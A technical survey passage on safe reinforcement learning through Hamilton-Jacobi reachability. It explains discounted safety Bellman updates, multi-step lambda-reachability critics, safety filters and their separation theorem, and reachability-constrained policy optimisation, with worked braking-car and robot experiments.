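A stricter threshold can compensate for the optimism. Suppose that every infeasible state leads to a violation within K steps, whatever the agent does. Akametalu and colleagues' argument then implies that every infeasible state has a value above −L(1 − γ^K), so any state at or below this level is feasible. For the point mass, they assumed a time limit of two seconds, which puts the threshold at −0.18L for a discount rate of 0.1 per second and −0.33L for a rate of 0.2. The lower rate gave the tighter approximation. The method works less well over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and K = 200, the threshold is −0.87L, which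 few safe states will meet. The designer must also know K, which is hard to establish without a model of the machine.

### The update for the safety critic

An agent without a model cannot work out f(s, a) for every action, so it learns the safety critic Q_h(s, a) instead of V. One round of learning has five steps:

1. In state s, take an action a and record h(s) and the next state s'.
2. Find the lowest estimate in the next state, m = min over a' of Q̄_h(s', a'). Here Q̄_h is the target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. If s' is a failure that ends the episode, set m = h(s').
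3. Compute the target y = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), m }.
4. Move the estimate towards the target, Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α( y − Q_h(s, a) ), where α is a small learning rate. With a neural network, take a gradient step on the squared gap instead.
5. Move the target network a little towards the critic, and repeat.

Suppose h(s) is −5, the current estimate is −4 and the estimate for the best next action is −2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × (−2) = −2.03, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from −4 to about −3.8. If actions are continuous, the agent trains a second network to minimise Q_h, and that network supplies the action in step 2. To evaluate a given policy instead of the safest one, the agent uses that policy's next action. The recursion assumes that s and a determine s'; if transitions are random, the sign of Q_h has a different meaning.

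The rule differs from ordinary Q-learning only in step 3, so existing software for learning from rewards needs few changes. In Q-learning, the target is the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. Akametalu and colleagues had already written down such an update for their equation but left testing it to later work.

Fisac and colleagues first checked the results of Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, using both value learning and policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The comparison with known solutions supports the equation. The larger experiments are evidence that the method runs with 18 state variables, but weaker evidence that the boundary it learns is correct, because grid methods cannot compute the true boundary at that size.

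Learning from samples adds further errors. The minimum in step 2 tends to select actions whose estimates are too low by chance, which makes the critic even more optimistic. The maximum in step 3 passes overestimates back to earlier states. To limit these overestimates, Chen and colleagues train two critics and use the smaller of the two estimates in the target. This reduces false alarms but also makes the critic more optimistic.

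### Raising γ during training

V_γ approaches V_h* as γ approaches 1, so training can start with a low γ and raise it over time, which is called annealing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the one-step critic's γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

The early phase removes the influence of the random initial weights. With γ = 0.9, seven rounds of exact updates more than halve any initial error. Each later increase in γ raises the solution or leaves it unchanged, because a larger γ gives more weight to the maximum in F, which is never below h. The estimates therefore approach each new solution from below, as they do in a grid solver that starts from V = h. As training continues, states move from apparently safe to unsafe, and with exact updates there are no false alarms.

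In the chain, the critic can predict the failure up to about 0.69/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and halving an error takes about the same number of rounds. Predicting the failure from ten times further away therefore makes error correction ten times slower.

The effect of small errors grows in the same proportion. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard bound for contractions. If one more round of updates would change the estimate by at most ε, the estimate is within ε/(1 − γ) of the solution. A remaining change of 0.01 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with γ = 0.9, 1 with γ = 0.99 and 10 with γ = 0.999. If h runs from −1 to +1, the last two bounds are too loose to be useful for determining the sign. At γ = 1 there is no guarantee, and the parked car's false alarm can persist forever. In practice γ has to stay below 1, so some of the optimism remains.

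### A discount that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the form that the 2018 work had rejected. They discount h itself, without a shift:

W(s) = min over π of max over t ≥ 0 of γ^t h(s_t).

Multiplying h by a positive number never changes its sign. W is therefore positive exactly when every policy leads to a violation, however far ahead. In discrete time it satisfies

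W(s) = max{ h(s), γ min over a of W(f(s, a)) },

which is a contraction by the same argument as before. In the chain, W equals γ^k, which is positive for every k. The errors at 7, 69 and 693 steps are gone.

Over an infinite horizon, this discounting gives every permanently safe state the value zero, whatever its margin. For example, if a policy keeps h at −1 forever and γ = 0.99, the discounted values are −1, −0.99, −0.9801 and so on, and their supremum is zero. W is therefore never negative, and the test for safety is whether it equals zero exactly, which a learned function will hardly ever pass. The cost critic in a CMDP has the same weakness. With a finite horizon of T steps, a state from which the policy keeps h at −1 has the value −γ^T, so some margin survives, but for T = 500 it is only −0.0066.

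El-Hajj and colleagues present their work as the missing link between reinforcement learning and the control barrier-value function of Choi and colleagues. The weight on h grows along the trajectory in Choi's function and shrinks in El-Hajj's. With a growing weight, the worst moment of a permanently safe trajectory with constant h is the present, so the function keeps its margin. But the corresponding recursion multiplies the next value by a number above one, which enlarges errors. A shrinking weight makes the recursion a contraction, but the function loses the margin.

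They tested their equation on a point mass that had to reach a target and on a car that drives at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. The point mass can reach the target from every state given unlimited time, so there was no boundary to check, and they compared the learned values with values computed on a grid. The car has three state variables, and a boundary separates its safe states from those where it can no longer avoid the obstacle. After up to 200,000 training steps, the plotted boundary was close to the one from a conventional solver, but they give no numerical error.

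In these tests the algorithm was given the dynamics. For each sampled state, it simulated every control in a finite set over a tenth of a second and used the best result as the target. El-Hajj and colleagues therefore call the method approximate dynamic programming, and note that learning from interaction would replace these simulations with sampled trajectories. They do not establish whether training converges when a neural network represents the function. The contraction proof covers exact updates, which shrink the error, but fitting a network after each update can increase it again.

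### Looking many steps ahead at once

Another drawback of a one-step update is that information about a failure spreads back by only one state per round. Chen and colleagues address this with λ-reachability, which uses targets that cover many steps. The method is based on TD(λ), a classic way of mixing short and long targets when learning about rewards.

For each training state, the algorithm draws a random number of steps n, where the probability of n = k is (1 − λ)λ^(k−1). The average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The algorithm then takes the largest h that the robot encountered over those n steps. With probability δ^n, the target is the larger of this value and the critic's estimate for the state at the end of those steps. Otherwise, the target is the largest recorded h.

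For λ = 0 every target covers a single step, and the average target is (1 − δ)h(s) + δ max{h(s), V(s')}. This is exactly the equation of Fisac and colleagues for a fixed policy, with δ in place of γ. Larger values of λ change the trade-off. The proof by Chen and colleagues gives a contraction factor equal to the average of δ^n, which works out as

ρ = (1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ).

For δ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 when λ = 0 but about 0.50 when λ = 0.99, so errors halve in one round instead of 69. The solution is also closer to the true value. In the chain with λ = δ = 0.99 and no cap on n, the value is 2 × 0.99^k × (1 + 0.01k) − 1, which has the correct sign up to 166 steps before the failure, compared with 68 for the one-step equation. The solution never exceeds the true value, so it is still optimistic, but it converges to the true value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed.

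Chen and colleagues tried the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints in their simulations and 29 in the physical version. They first trained a walking policy, then learned its safety value from recorded motion without changing the policy. On flat and rough ground, the constraint required the robot's body to stay above 0.2 metres and within 45 degrees of upright. In a third task, the robot also had to avoid balls launched at it every three to five seconds. The critic received between 123 and 310 numbers at each step, far too many for a grid-based method.

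They measured how early the first warning came, as a share of the longest possible lead time before a violation. They also counted false-safe states as a share of all states followed by a violation.

| Task | Lead time, λ = 0.99 | Lead time, one-step | False-safe, λ = 0.99 | False-safe, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
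| Simulation, balls | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Physical robot, pushes | 80.91% | 62.07% | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Physical robot, balls | 73.59% | 13.52% | 30.54% | 72.20% |

The gap in simulation is very large and grows steadily with λ. On flat ground, the lead time rises from 26% at λ = 0 to 57% at λ = 0.5 and almost 100% at λ = 0.95. Lowering δ has the opposite effect. With λ = 0.99, lowering it to 0.5 raises the share of false-safe states on flat ground from 0.21% to 17.54%.

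But part of the gap may come from the short training. In simulation, each critic had 2,000 gradient steps, and the target network moved 5% of the way towards the critic every tenth step, so it needed about 200 gradient steps to catch up with a change. One-step updates could therefore spread unsafe values back only about ten time steps during the whole run, apart from what the network generalised to similar states. The critics also started with a strongly safe value everywhere, so states that these updates had not reached still looked safe. This is a fair test of learning speed, but how much of the gap would remain after much longer training is unknown.

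The results on the physical robot are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained these critics in simulation and applied them to recordings of the real machine. The λ-reachability critic was trained with several objective terms that the one-step critic lacked, including one that directly rewarded the correct sign, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the multi-step targets. All the critics came from a single random seed. A third critic, which learned directly from the worst value in each complete episode, still missed 20% of the dangerous states after pushes and 23% with balls, so much of the remaining error must come from differences between the simulation and the real robot.

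A longer horizon was not always better on the real machine. After pushes, λ = 0.5 gave a lead time of 84%, slightly more than λ = 0.99 did. Chen and colleagues suggest that long-horizon targets depend on predictable motion, which is rare with noisy joint sensors. The longer horizon did much better with a flying ball, which they tracked with a motion capture system and which is easier to predict.

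The experiments concern V_h^π for one fixed policy. Long targets make V_h* harder to learn, because a recorded trajectory reflects the actions the robot took. If the robot steered badly and hit a wall ten steps later, the recorded maximum includes the crash, even if a better policy would have avoided it. A one-step target avoids this by taking the minimum over actions again in every state. Chen and colleagues propose using their targets in algorithms that also improve the policy but have not yet tested this.

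## Switching between a task policy and a safe policy, 2018 to 2026

An agent that only minimises the safety critic Q_h stays safe but does nothing useful. The simplest remedy is to train a second policy on reward alone, let it choose the actions, and override it only when a choice is dangerous. At each step the agent

1. takes a proposed action a_task from the task policy,
2. evaluates Q_h(s, a_task), and
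3. executes a_task if Q_h(s, a_task) ≤ −ε, and otherwise the action of the safe policy, which minimises Q_h(s, a).

The threshold ε is a margin of zero or more. For a distance constraint in metres, ε = 0.5 reserves half a metre of clearance. Unlike an exact safety critic, a learned one needs a margin because discounting makes it optimistic.

This switching rule is one form of safety filter. Another form replaces an infeasible action with the closest feasible one, which interferes less with the task policy but requires an optimisation at every step.

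### Feasible actions for the braking car

The feasible action set of a state s contains every action with Q_h*(s, a) ≤ 0. Suppose the car on the wet road is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It holds a braking rate a for one second and brakes fully afterwards. At the end of that second its speed is 20 − a and its distance is 30 + a/2, so

Q_h*(s, a) = (20 − a)²/10 − (30 + a/2) = 10 − 4.5a + 0.1a².

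This is at most zero if the car brakes at about 2.34 m/s² or more. From 100 metres, the constant term is −40 instead of 10, so any braking rate is feasible, including zero. The same calculation gives these limits for other distances.

| Distance at 20 m/s | Lowest feasible braking rate |
|---|---|
| 60 m or more | 0 |
| 55 m | 1.14 m/s² |
| 50 m | 2.34 m/s² |
| 45 m | 3.63 m/s² |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² |
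| under 40 m | no feasible action |

The constraint restricts the task policy only between 40 and 60 metres. This band is as wide as the distance the car covers in one second, and it would be two metres wide if the car chose a new action every tenth of a second.

In discrete time, the rule has to test the action as well as the state. At 41 metres V_h* is −1, so the state is feasible, but coasting for one second takes the car to 21 metres, where it can no longer stop. In continuous time, testing the state is enough because the car cannot jump over the boundary.

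### A quadrotor that learns in flight

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017; journal publication 2018) applied the rule to a real quadrotor learning to follow a vertical path in a room 2.8 metres high. The state had only two dimensions, height and vertical speed, so a grid solver could compute V_h*. The researchers modelled the motion with a simple formula plus an unknown disturbance, which they at first assumed stayed within ±1.5 m/s². The learning controller acted wherever V_h* was negative, and the safe controller acted everywhere else.

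All the learning controller's weights started at zero, so the quadrotor fell at first. When it reached the boundary of the feasible set, the safe controller applied full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. Control then alternated between the two controllers for several seconds. After about 40 seconds the learning controller was able to make the quadrotor climb towards its target, and after 60 the quadrotor roughly followed the path, with overrides only during steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed, but the overrides slowed learning because data recorded under the safe controller contained little information about the effect of the learning controller's commands.

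The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed range. In a second flight, the quadrotor therefore measured the disturbance and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the disturbance at every state and how uncertain each estimate is. After ten seconds it replaced the assumed range with the model's 95% interval and recomputed the feasible set, which took about two seconds. With so little data, the interval was too narrow and the new set too large. An additional condition let the learning controller keep control only while the latest measurements indicated that the disturbance was probably within the assumed range. This condition kept the quadrotor away from the floor until 20 seconds of data had produced a better set.

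In a third experiment, a fan started blowing at a lighter quadrotor in mid-flight. The quadrotor struck the floor repeatedly without the additional condition, but stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight when the condition was used.

Intervening early can help because V_h* defines nested safe sets. For any margin m, the states with V_h* ≤ −m form a control invariant set. If the assumed range is correct at the states where V_h* equals −m, the safe controller can keep the quadrotor inside that set, even if the range is wrong elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues proved this, but checking the range at all of those states was too slow to do in flight. In the experiments, they checked it only at the current state, which gives a weaker guarantee.

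### Learning both policies from samples

For a machine without known equations, the agent must learn the critic and the safe policy as well. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used a safety critic that estimates the discounted probability of a violation instead of the worst value of h. With c(s) = 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 elsewhere, it satisfies

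Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[ Q_risk(s', a') ].

A recovery policy takes over when Q_risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold, which is the same switching rule with a different critic. Q_risk also differs from Q_h* in describing the combined behaviour of the two current policies rather than the safest possible behaviour.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded transitions that include violations, so that the agent doesn't have to cause all the violations itself. For a task in which a gripper lifts one block without toppling its neighbours, the recordings contained 20,000 transitions, 363 of which included violating states. Using 1,000 transitions also gave good results.

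The tests of Recovery RL covered six simulated tasks and a surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using a camera. The score was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and three times as high on the robot. Four of the five rival methods used the same pretrained critic but built it into the task policy's objective, so the advantage probably comes from the separate recovery policy. In the block-lifting tasks, however, only a recovery policy that planned with a learned dynamics model did well.

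Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block-lifting task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already active in more than 95% of cases. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was unable to avoid the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never active at a violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

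The late alarms are to be expected with these settings. A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has Q_risk = γ^k. With the discount factors and thresholds used, such a violation triggers the recovery policy only when it is two to eight steps away, depending on the task. Higher discount factors would trigger it earlier, but they made safe and unsafe states harder to tell apart.

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) returned to the reachability critic in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, applying it to a simulated racing car that sees the track through a camera. The constraint function is minus the distance to the edge of the road. The car compresses each 192 by 144 pixel image and its speed into 40 numbers, as Ganai and colleagues note, whereas the quadrotor's grid had two dimensions. The car learns one actor-critic pair for lap performance and another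 for safety, and the safety actor takes over when Q_h of the proposed action rises above −ε.

Chen and colleagues tested the discounted safety Bellman equation on two small systems with known feasible sets before applying it to racing. With the same training data, it produced more accurate critics than two alternative learning rules and needed fewer samples. In Safety Gym, the full method had significantly fewer violations than other constrained methods. It also set a new best result on the racing benchmark, with the largest benefit early in training, though the car still left the road at times.

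They argued that the constraint no longer depends on the task policy, because V_h* describes the safest policy whatever the task policy does. The constrained problem therefore splits into two unconstrained ones. This is convenient for learning, but the two solutions, joined by a switch, may not achieve as much reward as the best safe policy. A condition on V_h* alone limits only where the agent may start, so the switch has to restrict its actions, and many researchers suspected that it also reduces reward.

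### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a perfect filter costs nothing in this sense. Their theorem compares two decision processes.

The safety-critical process is a Markov decision process with a failure set. The agent maximises expected discounted reward, subject to avoiding the failure set at every step with probability one. Let Ω be the largest feasible set. An action is feasible in a state of Ω if every possible next state is also in Ω.

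The filtered process has no constraint. A filter φ turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a), and the agent experiences the result as if it were part of the environment:

next state drawn from P(s' | s, φ(s, a)), reward r(s, φ(s, a)).

The filter is perfect if, in every state of Ω, it outputs only feasible actions and leaves every feasible action unchanged. For the car at 50 metres, a perfect filter passes any braking rate from 2.34 to 5 m/s² and replaces any lower rate with one in that range.

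The theorem makes three claims about an agent that starts in Ω and trains in the filtered process:

- The agent never enters the failure set, during training or afterwards, whatever it proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges here.
- A policy whose value is within δ of the best in the filtered process is, when run through the same filter, within δ of the best safe policy.

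The first claim holds because, by the filter's definition, every executed action leads back into Ω. The second holds as long as the filter doesn't change, because the filtered process is then an ordinary decision process. The algorithm's usual requirements, such as trying enough different actions, still apply to that process.

The proof of the third claim compares the two Bellman equations for reward. In the filtered process, the best value of a state is

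V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s')] },

where s' follows the executed action. As a runs over all actions, φ(s, a) runs over exactly the feasible ones: the first condition rules out any others, and the second ensures that none is missing. The maximum is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over feasible a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')] },

which is the Bellman equation of the safety-critical process. Since the two updates are the same contraction, they have the same fixed point. A policy's reward in the filtered process is also the reward that its executed actions earn in the real one, so a near-optimal policy in the first gives a near-optimal safe policy in the second.

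The argument does not depend on which action the filter substitutes. Full braking and the gentlest feasible braking lead to the same optimum, although one may be easier to learn with.

### Why the reward critic needs the filter during training

The safety critic can be learned without any knowledge of the task, but the reward critic depends on the filter. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route L leads to a fork, where one exit pays 10 but ends in a violation and the other pays 1 safely. Route R pays 5 safely. (There is no discounting.)

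The filter allows either route at the start because L still has a safe exit. A reward critic trained without the filter learns that L has a value of 10, so the agent goes there. At the fork, the filter blocks the unsafe exit, and the agent receives a reward of 1. A critic trained with the filter learns that L has a value of 1.

| Reward critic | Value of L | Value of R | Choice | Reward received |
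|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | 10 | 5 | L | 1 |
| Trained with the filter | 1 | 5 | R | 5 |

A better filter would not fix the first case, because the filter made no mistakes there. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that a filter making the smallest change to each action ignores long-term reward, so a fixed task policy can be suboptimal once it is filtered.

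In the example, the agent could earn 10 without the constraint. The filtered agent earns 5, the most any safe policy can earn. The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, so it rules out any loss from the filter beyond the 5 lost to the constraint itself.

Training with the filter also depends on which action the agent records. Suppose the agent proposes the unsafe exit, the filter substitutes the safe one, and the agent records only the executed action. The critic gets no data on what follows when the agent proposes the unsafe exit, so its estimate for that action remains a guess. If the guess is high, the agent keeps proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues had addressed this problem by storing the proposed action with the reward and next state that followed. Without this relabelling, their agent rarely completed the block-lifting task.

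With Q-learning, another solution is to record the executed actions but maximise only over feasible actions when computing the target. This gives the right-hand side of the safety-critical Bellman equation directly. The maximisation is easy with a few discrete actions but harder with continuous ones, because finding the best feasible action is then a constrained optimisation problem.

### The theorem in Safety Gymnasium

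Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The car receives 72 sensor readings per step in Goal and 40 in Circle.

Two filters use a safety critic and a safe policy that were first trained with reinforcement learning for two million steps. The value-based filter applies the switching rule with a margin of 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safe policy, and accepts the action only if the car nearly stops without a violation. Since a stationary car is safe in these tasks, a successful simulation proves that the action is feasible.

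A standard algorithm then trained the task policy with each filter in place, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, using five random seeds. The comparison also included CPO, the constrained method from 2017, and the standard algorithm without a filter, with episodes ending at a violation.

The car had no violations in any run with the rollout-based filter, and some with the value-based filter, though fewer than with either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered policies matched the final reward of the unfiltered one, while CPO needed much longer training to reach it. On Circle, the rollout-based filter gave the highest reward and the fastest learning, probably because the reward for speed pushes an unfiltered car towards the wall, so it wastes many episodes on crashes.

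These results agree with the theorem, but two details limit how far they support it. The violation counts exclude the two million steps that trained the safety critic, more than ten times the length of task training. The filter with no violations also needs a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly at every step. An agent with only the critic has to use the value-based filter, whose margins the experimenters tuned for high reward and few violations.

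### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the filter uses the exact largest feasible set. If the filter protects a smaller control invariant set, the same proof applies to that set, so the agent stays safe and earns the highest reward possible without leaving it. The lost reward can still be large. In the two-route example, wrongly rejecting R would reduce the reward from 5 to 1. If the filter accepts false-safe states, the first claim fails, and the agent may tend to enter those states because a task policy trained on reward alone is optimized to choose the highest-reward actions the filter allows.

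Discounting tends to make a learned critic err in this second direction, toward optimism. A margin ε offsets the optimism in many states, but it also makes the filter reject some safe actions. The designer therefore still trades reward against safety when choosing ε, but does so by weighing the filter's errors rather than by setting the penalty for a crash.

The agent must also start in the largest feasible set. Outside it no action is feasible, so a perfect filter has nothing to output. The switching rule still gives an answer there, namely the action with the lowest Q_h. A filter that looks for the closest feasible action does not, and Zhang and colleagues built theirs to handle both cases. It is a neural network that receives the state and the proposed action and outputs an executed action a, trained to minimise

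|a − a_task|² + λ max{ 0, Q_h(s, a) + δ },

where δ is a small margin and λ a large weight. If feasible actions exist, the second term pushes a into the feasible set and the first keeps it close to the proposal. If none exist, the second term dominates and a approaches the least harmful action. With exact minimisation, its predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot receives a push too strong to resist while standing near a protected area that represents a person. It gives up its balance and falls away from the area, although no part of its reward asks for this.

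Finally, training and deployment must use the same filter. Training behind a filter gives a task policy no incentive to avoid proposing unsafe actions if the filter's substitutes still earn high reward. The car may learn never to brake for the wall because the filter brakes for it, and would then crash without the filter. Changing the filter can also cause problems, since a stricter one may block the exit that made a route worth taking.

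Many practical methods break this last assumption during training because they improve the critic and the task policy together, so the filtered process changes while the agent is learning in it. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledged that the standard theory therefore does not cover their method. Zhang and colleagues hold the filter fixed during each update of the task policy, which reduces the problem without removing it.

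### Jittery overrides and flat critics

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues object to switching in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) because the filter acts only near the boundary. If the task policy keeps choosing actions that would cross it, the filter makes repeated abrupt, erratic corrections, which are especially unwelcome when a person shares control. Such corrections occurred in the quadrotor's first seconds above the floor.

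Training with the filter in place partly answers this objection. If the reward penalises hard braking and a car proposes too little braking at 50 metres, the filter applies full braking and the car receives the penalty. The car can do better by proposing a gentler feasible rate or by slowing down earlier, so that the filter rarely has to intervene. But if the reward doesn't penalise jerky motion, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will avoid it. The designer has to include smoothness in the reward or use a filter that makes smaller corrections.

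Learning behind a filter can also stall. At 50 metres, the switching rule turns every proposed braking rate between 0 and 2.34 m/s², 47% of the range, into full braking. These proposals all have the same outcome, so the reward critic is flat there and gives the task policy no direction in which to improve. This is called action aliasing. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a stalled run on a pole-balancing task in which the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the learned value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range. In a healthy run, it varied by 1.14. That filter used a barrier function, but a reachability filter maps actions together in the same way.

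The remedy was a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, and a critic trained on proposed actions. No run stalled with both changes, but one in ten still stalled with the penalty and a critic trained on executed actions. If the filter is perfect, the penalty does not change the best achievable reward, because the agent can always propose the action the filter would have executed and get the same result without a penalty. The penalty also makes the policy less dependent on the filter.

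### How much reward learned filters cost

Results with learned filters vary widely. Rao and colleagues compared a switching filter with their own method, which combines reward and safety in a single value function, on 11 simulated tasks with an adversarial disturbance. The filter kept violations low, with an average cost of zero in seven tasks and at most 0.35 in the others. But in ten of the tasks it earned between 28% and 92% of the combined method's reward. On one walking task, the filter averaged 973 and the combined method averaged 2,870.

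A fully trained task policy with a perfect filter would perform at least as well as any safe policy. This gap could come from an overcautious filter or from a task policy that had not learned to work with its filter. Guarding against the worst disturbance also shrinks the feasible set, so caution reduces task performance further.

Zhang and colleagues report a much smaller loss of reward on a simulated humanoid with 29 controlled joints that had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area. Their task policy, trained with the filter in place, kept 97% of the reward earned without the filter and had a safety rate of 99.95%. They do not call this a guarantee, because the filter only approximates a perfect one. A failure rate of one in 2,000 would be too high for a robot that works beside people every day.

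When a filter works well, violations become rare, so its critic gets fewer examples of the states where its accuracy matters most and can forget what it learned about them. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep old unsafe and near-boundary transitions in a large memory. They also let the safe policy take control at random on some training runs, so that the critic trains on the actions it will later recommend.

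## Reachability as the constraint in the learning problem, from 2022

An agent whose task policy may be unsafe on its own needs a safety filter for as long as it operates. The alternative is to train a single policy that earns reward and satisfies the constraint by itself. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) were the first to do this with a reachability constraint, in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the CMDP's limit on expected cost with the condition that the safety value function is at most zero.

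### The safety value of the current policy

The filter relies on V_h*, the value under the safest policy. A policy that also pursues reward takes more risk, so Yu and colleagues use V_h^π, the largest h that the current policy π will encounter. It satisfies the self-consistency condition

V_h^π(s) = max{ h(s), V_h^π(s') },

where s' is the state that follows s under π. The proof splits the trajectory into its first state and the rest, as for the safety Bellman equation. The policy and the dynamics depend only on the state, so the rest is the trajectory that π would produce from s', and its largest h is V_h^π(s'). There is no minimum over actions, because π has already chosen the action. The condition also implies that V_h^π never rises along the policy's own trajectory, so a policy that starts in its feasible set stays in it.

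Suppose the car on the wet road always brakes at 2.5 m/s², half its maximum. From 20 m/s it then needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. At 50 metres from the wall, V_h^π is +30, while V_h* is −10. The state is feasible, but the car crashes from it under this policy, so training has to change the policy.

If the reward penalises braking, the best safe policy uses all the available distance and stops right at the wall. V_h^π is then zero even at 100 metres, where V_h* is −60. Both functions give the same set of safe states, but a policy optimised for reward may have no margin, so a small error in the critic can cause a violation.

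### The constrained problem

Let Ω again be the largest feasible set, and let d_0 be the distribution of starting states. Yu and colleagues state the problem as

maximise E[ V_r^π(s) · 1{s in Ω} − V_h^π(s) · 1{s not in Ω} ]

subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s in Ω.

The expectation runs over starting states drawn from d_0, and the symbol 1{...} equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. From a feasible start the policy maximises return and must never violate the constraint. From an infeasible start a violation is certain, so the policy ignores reward and makes the worst violation as small as possible. The problem differs from a CMDP in four places:

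| | CMDP | Reachability constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Limited quantity | Discounted sum of costs | Largest future value of h |
| Starting states | One average over all of them | A separate condition for each |
| Limit | A budget that the designer chooses | Zero |
| Infeasible starts | Raise the average cost | Exempt, with V_h^π as the objective |

If the car starts too close to the wall in one episode out of a hundred, a CMDP with a budget of zero has no solution. The reachability problem in the last row still has one, because it imposes the constraint only on the other 99 starts.

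The choice of starting states determines which states the constraint covers. If they include all of Ω, the constraint requires V_h^π to be at most zero on the whole of Ω, so every policy that satisfies it has Ω as its feasible set. If every episode starts 100 metres from the wall, the constraint covers only the states that the policy reaches from there. A gust may then push the car into another state that is feasible but for which the policy has never learned the right action.

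Yu and colleagues point out that the formulation also covers budgets. For the electric car that must not run out of charge, the state can include the remaining energy, and h can be the negative of that energy. V_h^π is then at most zero exactly when the car stays within its battery capacity on that trip.

### A multiplier for every state

A CMDP has one constraint, so one multiplier λ is enough. Here each feasible starting state has its own constraint and needs its own multiplier. The braking car shows why. It travels at 20 m/s, d metres from the wall, brakes at a rate a for one second and brakes fully afterwards, so that Q_h = 60 − d − 4.5a + 0.1a². Suppose the reward is −a² for that first second, and ignore later rewards. For a given λ, the car minimises

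a² + λ( 60 − d − 4.5a + 0.1a² ).

The distance d appears only in a term that does not involve a. With a single λ, the car therefore brakes equally hard at every distance. If λ is 1.16 it brakes at 2.34 m/s², which is exactly right at 50 metres. At 45 metres the same braking takes it five metres past the wall, and at 100 metres it didn't need to brake at all. The correct multiplier depends on the distance:

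| Distance | Lowest feasible braking rate | Multiplier that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m or more | 0 | 0 |
| 55 m | 1.14 m/s² | 0.53 |
| 50 m | 2.34 m/s² | 1.16 |
| 45 m | 3.63 m/s² | 1.92 |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 2.86 or more |
| under 40 m | none | grows without limit |

Yu and colleagues therefore use a statewise multiplier λ(s), represented by a neural network. Training raises λ(s) in states where V_h^π is positive and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, in states where V_h^π is negative. Once λ(s) reaches zero in a state, training optimizes the policy there only for reward.

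The multiplier λ(s) diverges in an infeasible state. At 30 metres, V_h^π is at least 10 even under full braking, so every update raises λ(s). Yu and colleagues prevent this by capping λ(s) at λ_max.

The cap also removes another difficulty. The problem statement refers to Ω, which is unknown at the start, and Ganai and colleagues describe finding it as the main challenge in solving the problem. Yu and colleagues drop Ω from the objective and solve

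min over π, max over λ(s) between 0 and λ_max, of E[ −V_r^π(s) + λ(s) V_h^π(s) ].

If a starting state is infeasible, its multiplier rises to the cap, λ_max. When the cap is large, the safety term outweighs the reward and the policy minimises V_h^π there, as the original problem requires. If the state is feasible, its multiplier can settle at a finite value. The multipliers separate feasible from infeasible states during training, so the algorithm doesn't need Ω as an input. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches that of the original problem as λ_max goes to infinity, if both problems have a unique solution.

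In practice the cap on the multiplier is finite, and nobody knows beforehand how high it must be. For the car, anything above 2.86 works. With a cap of 1, the car at 50 metres would brake at only 2.05 m/s² and hit the wall. The proof assumes that the action in each state can be chosen separately, but a neural network shares its weights between states, so very large multipliers in infeasible states can distort the policy in feasible states nearby. A multiplier at the cap does not prove that a state is infeasible, since the policy may not have learned the right action yet.

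### The algorithm

The agent trains four networks: the reward critic Q_r, the safety critic Q_h, the policy π and the multiplier λ. Each round has five steps.

1. Act in state s, and record the action a, the reward r, the constraint value h(s) and the next state s'.
2. Update the reward critic by reducing ½( Q_r(s, a) − r − γQ_r(s', π(s')) )².
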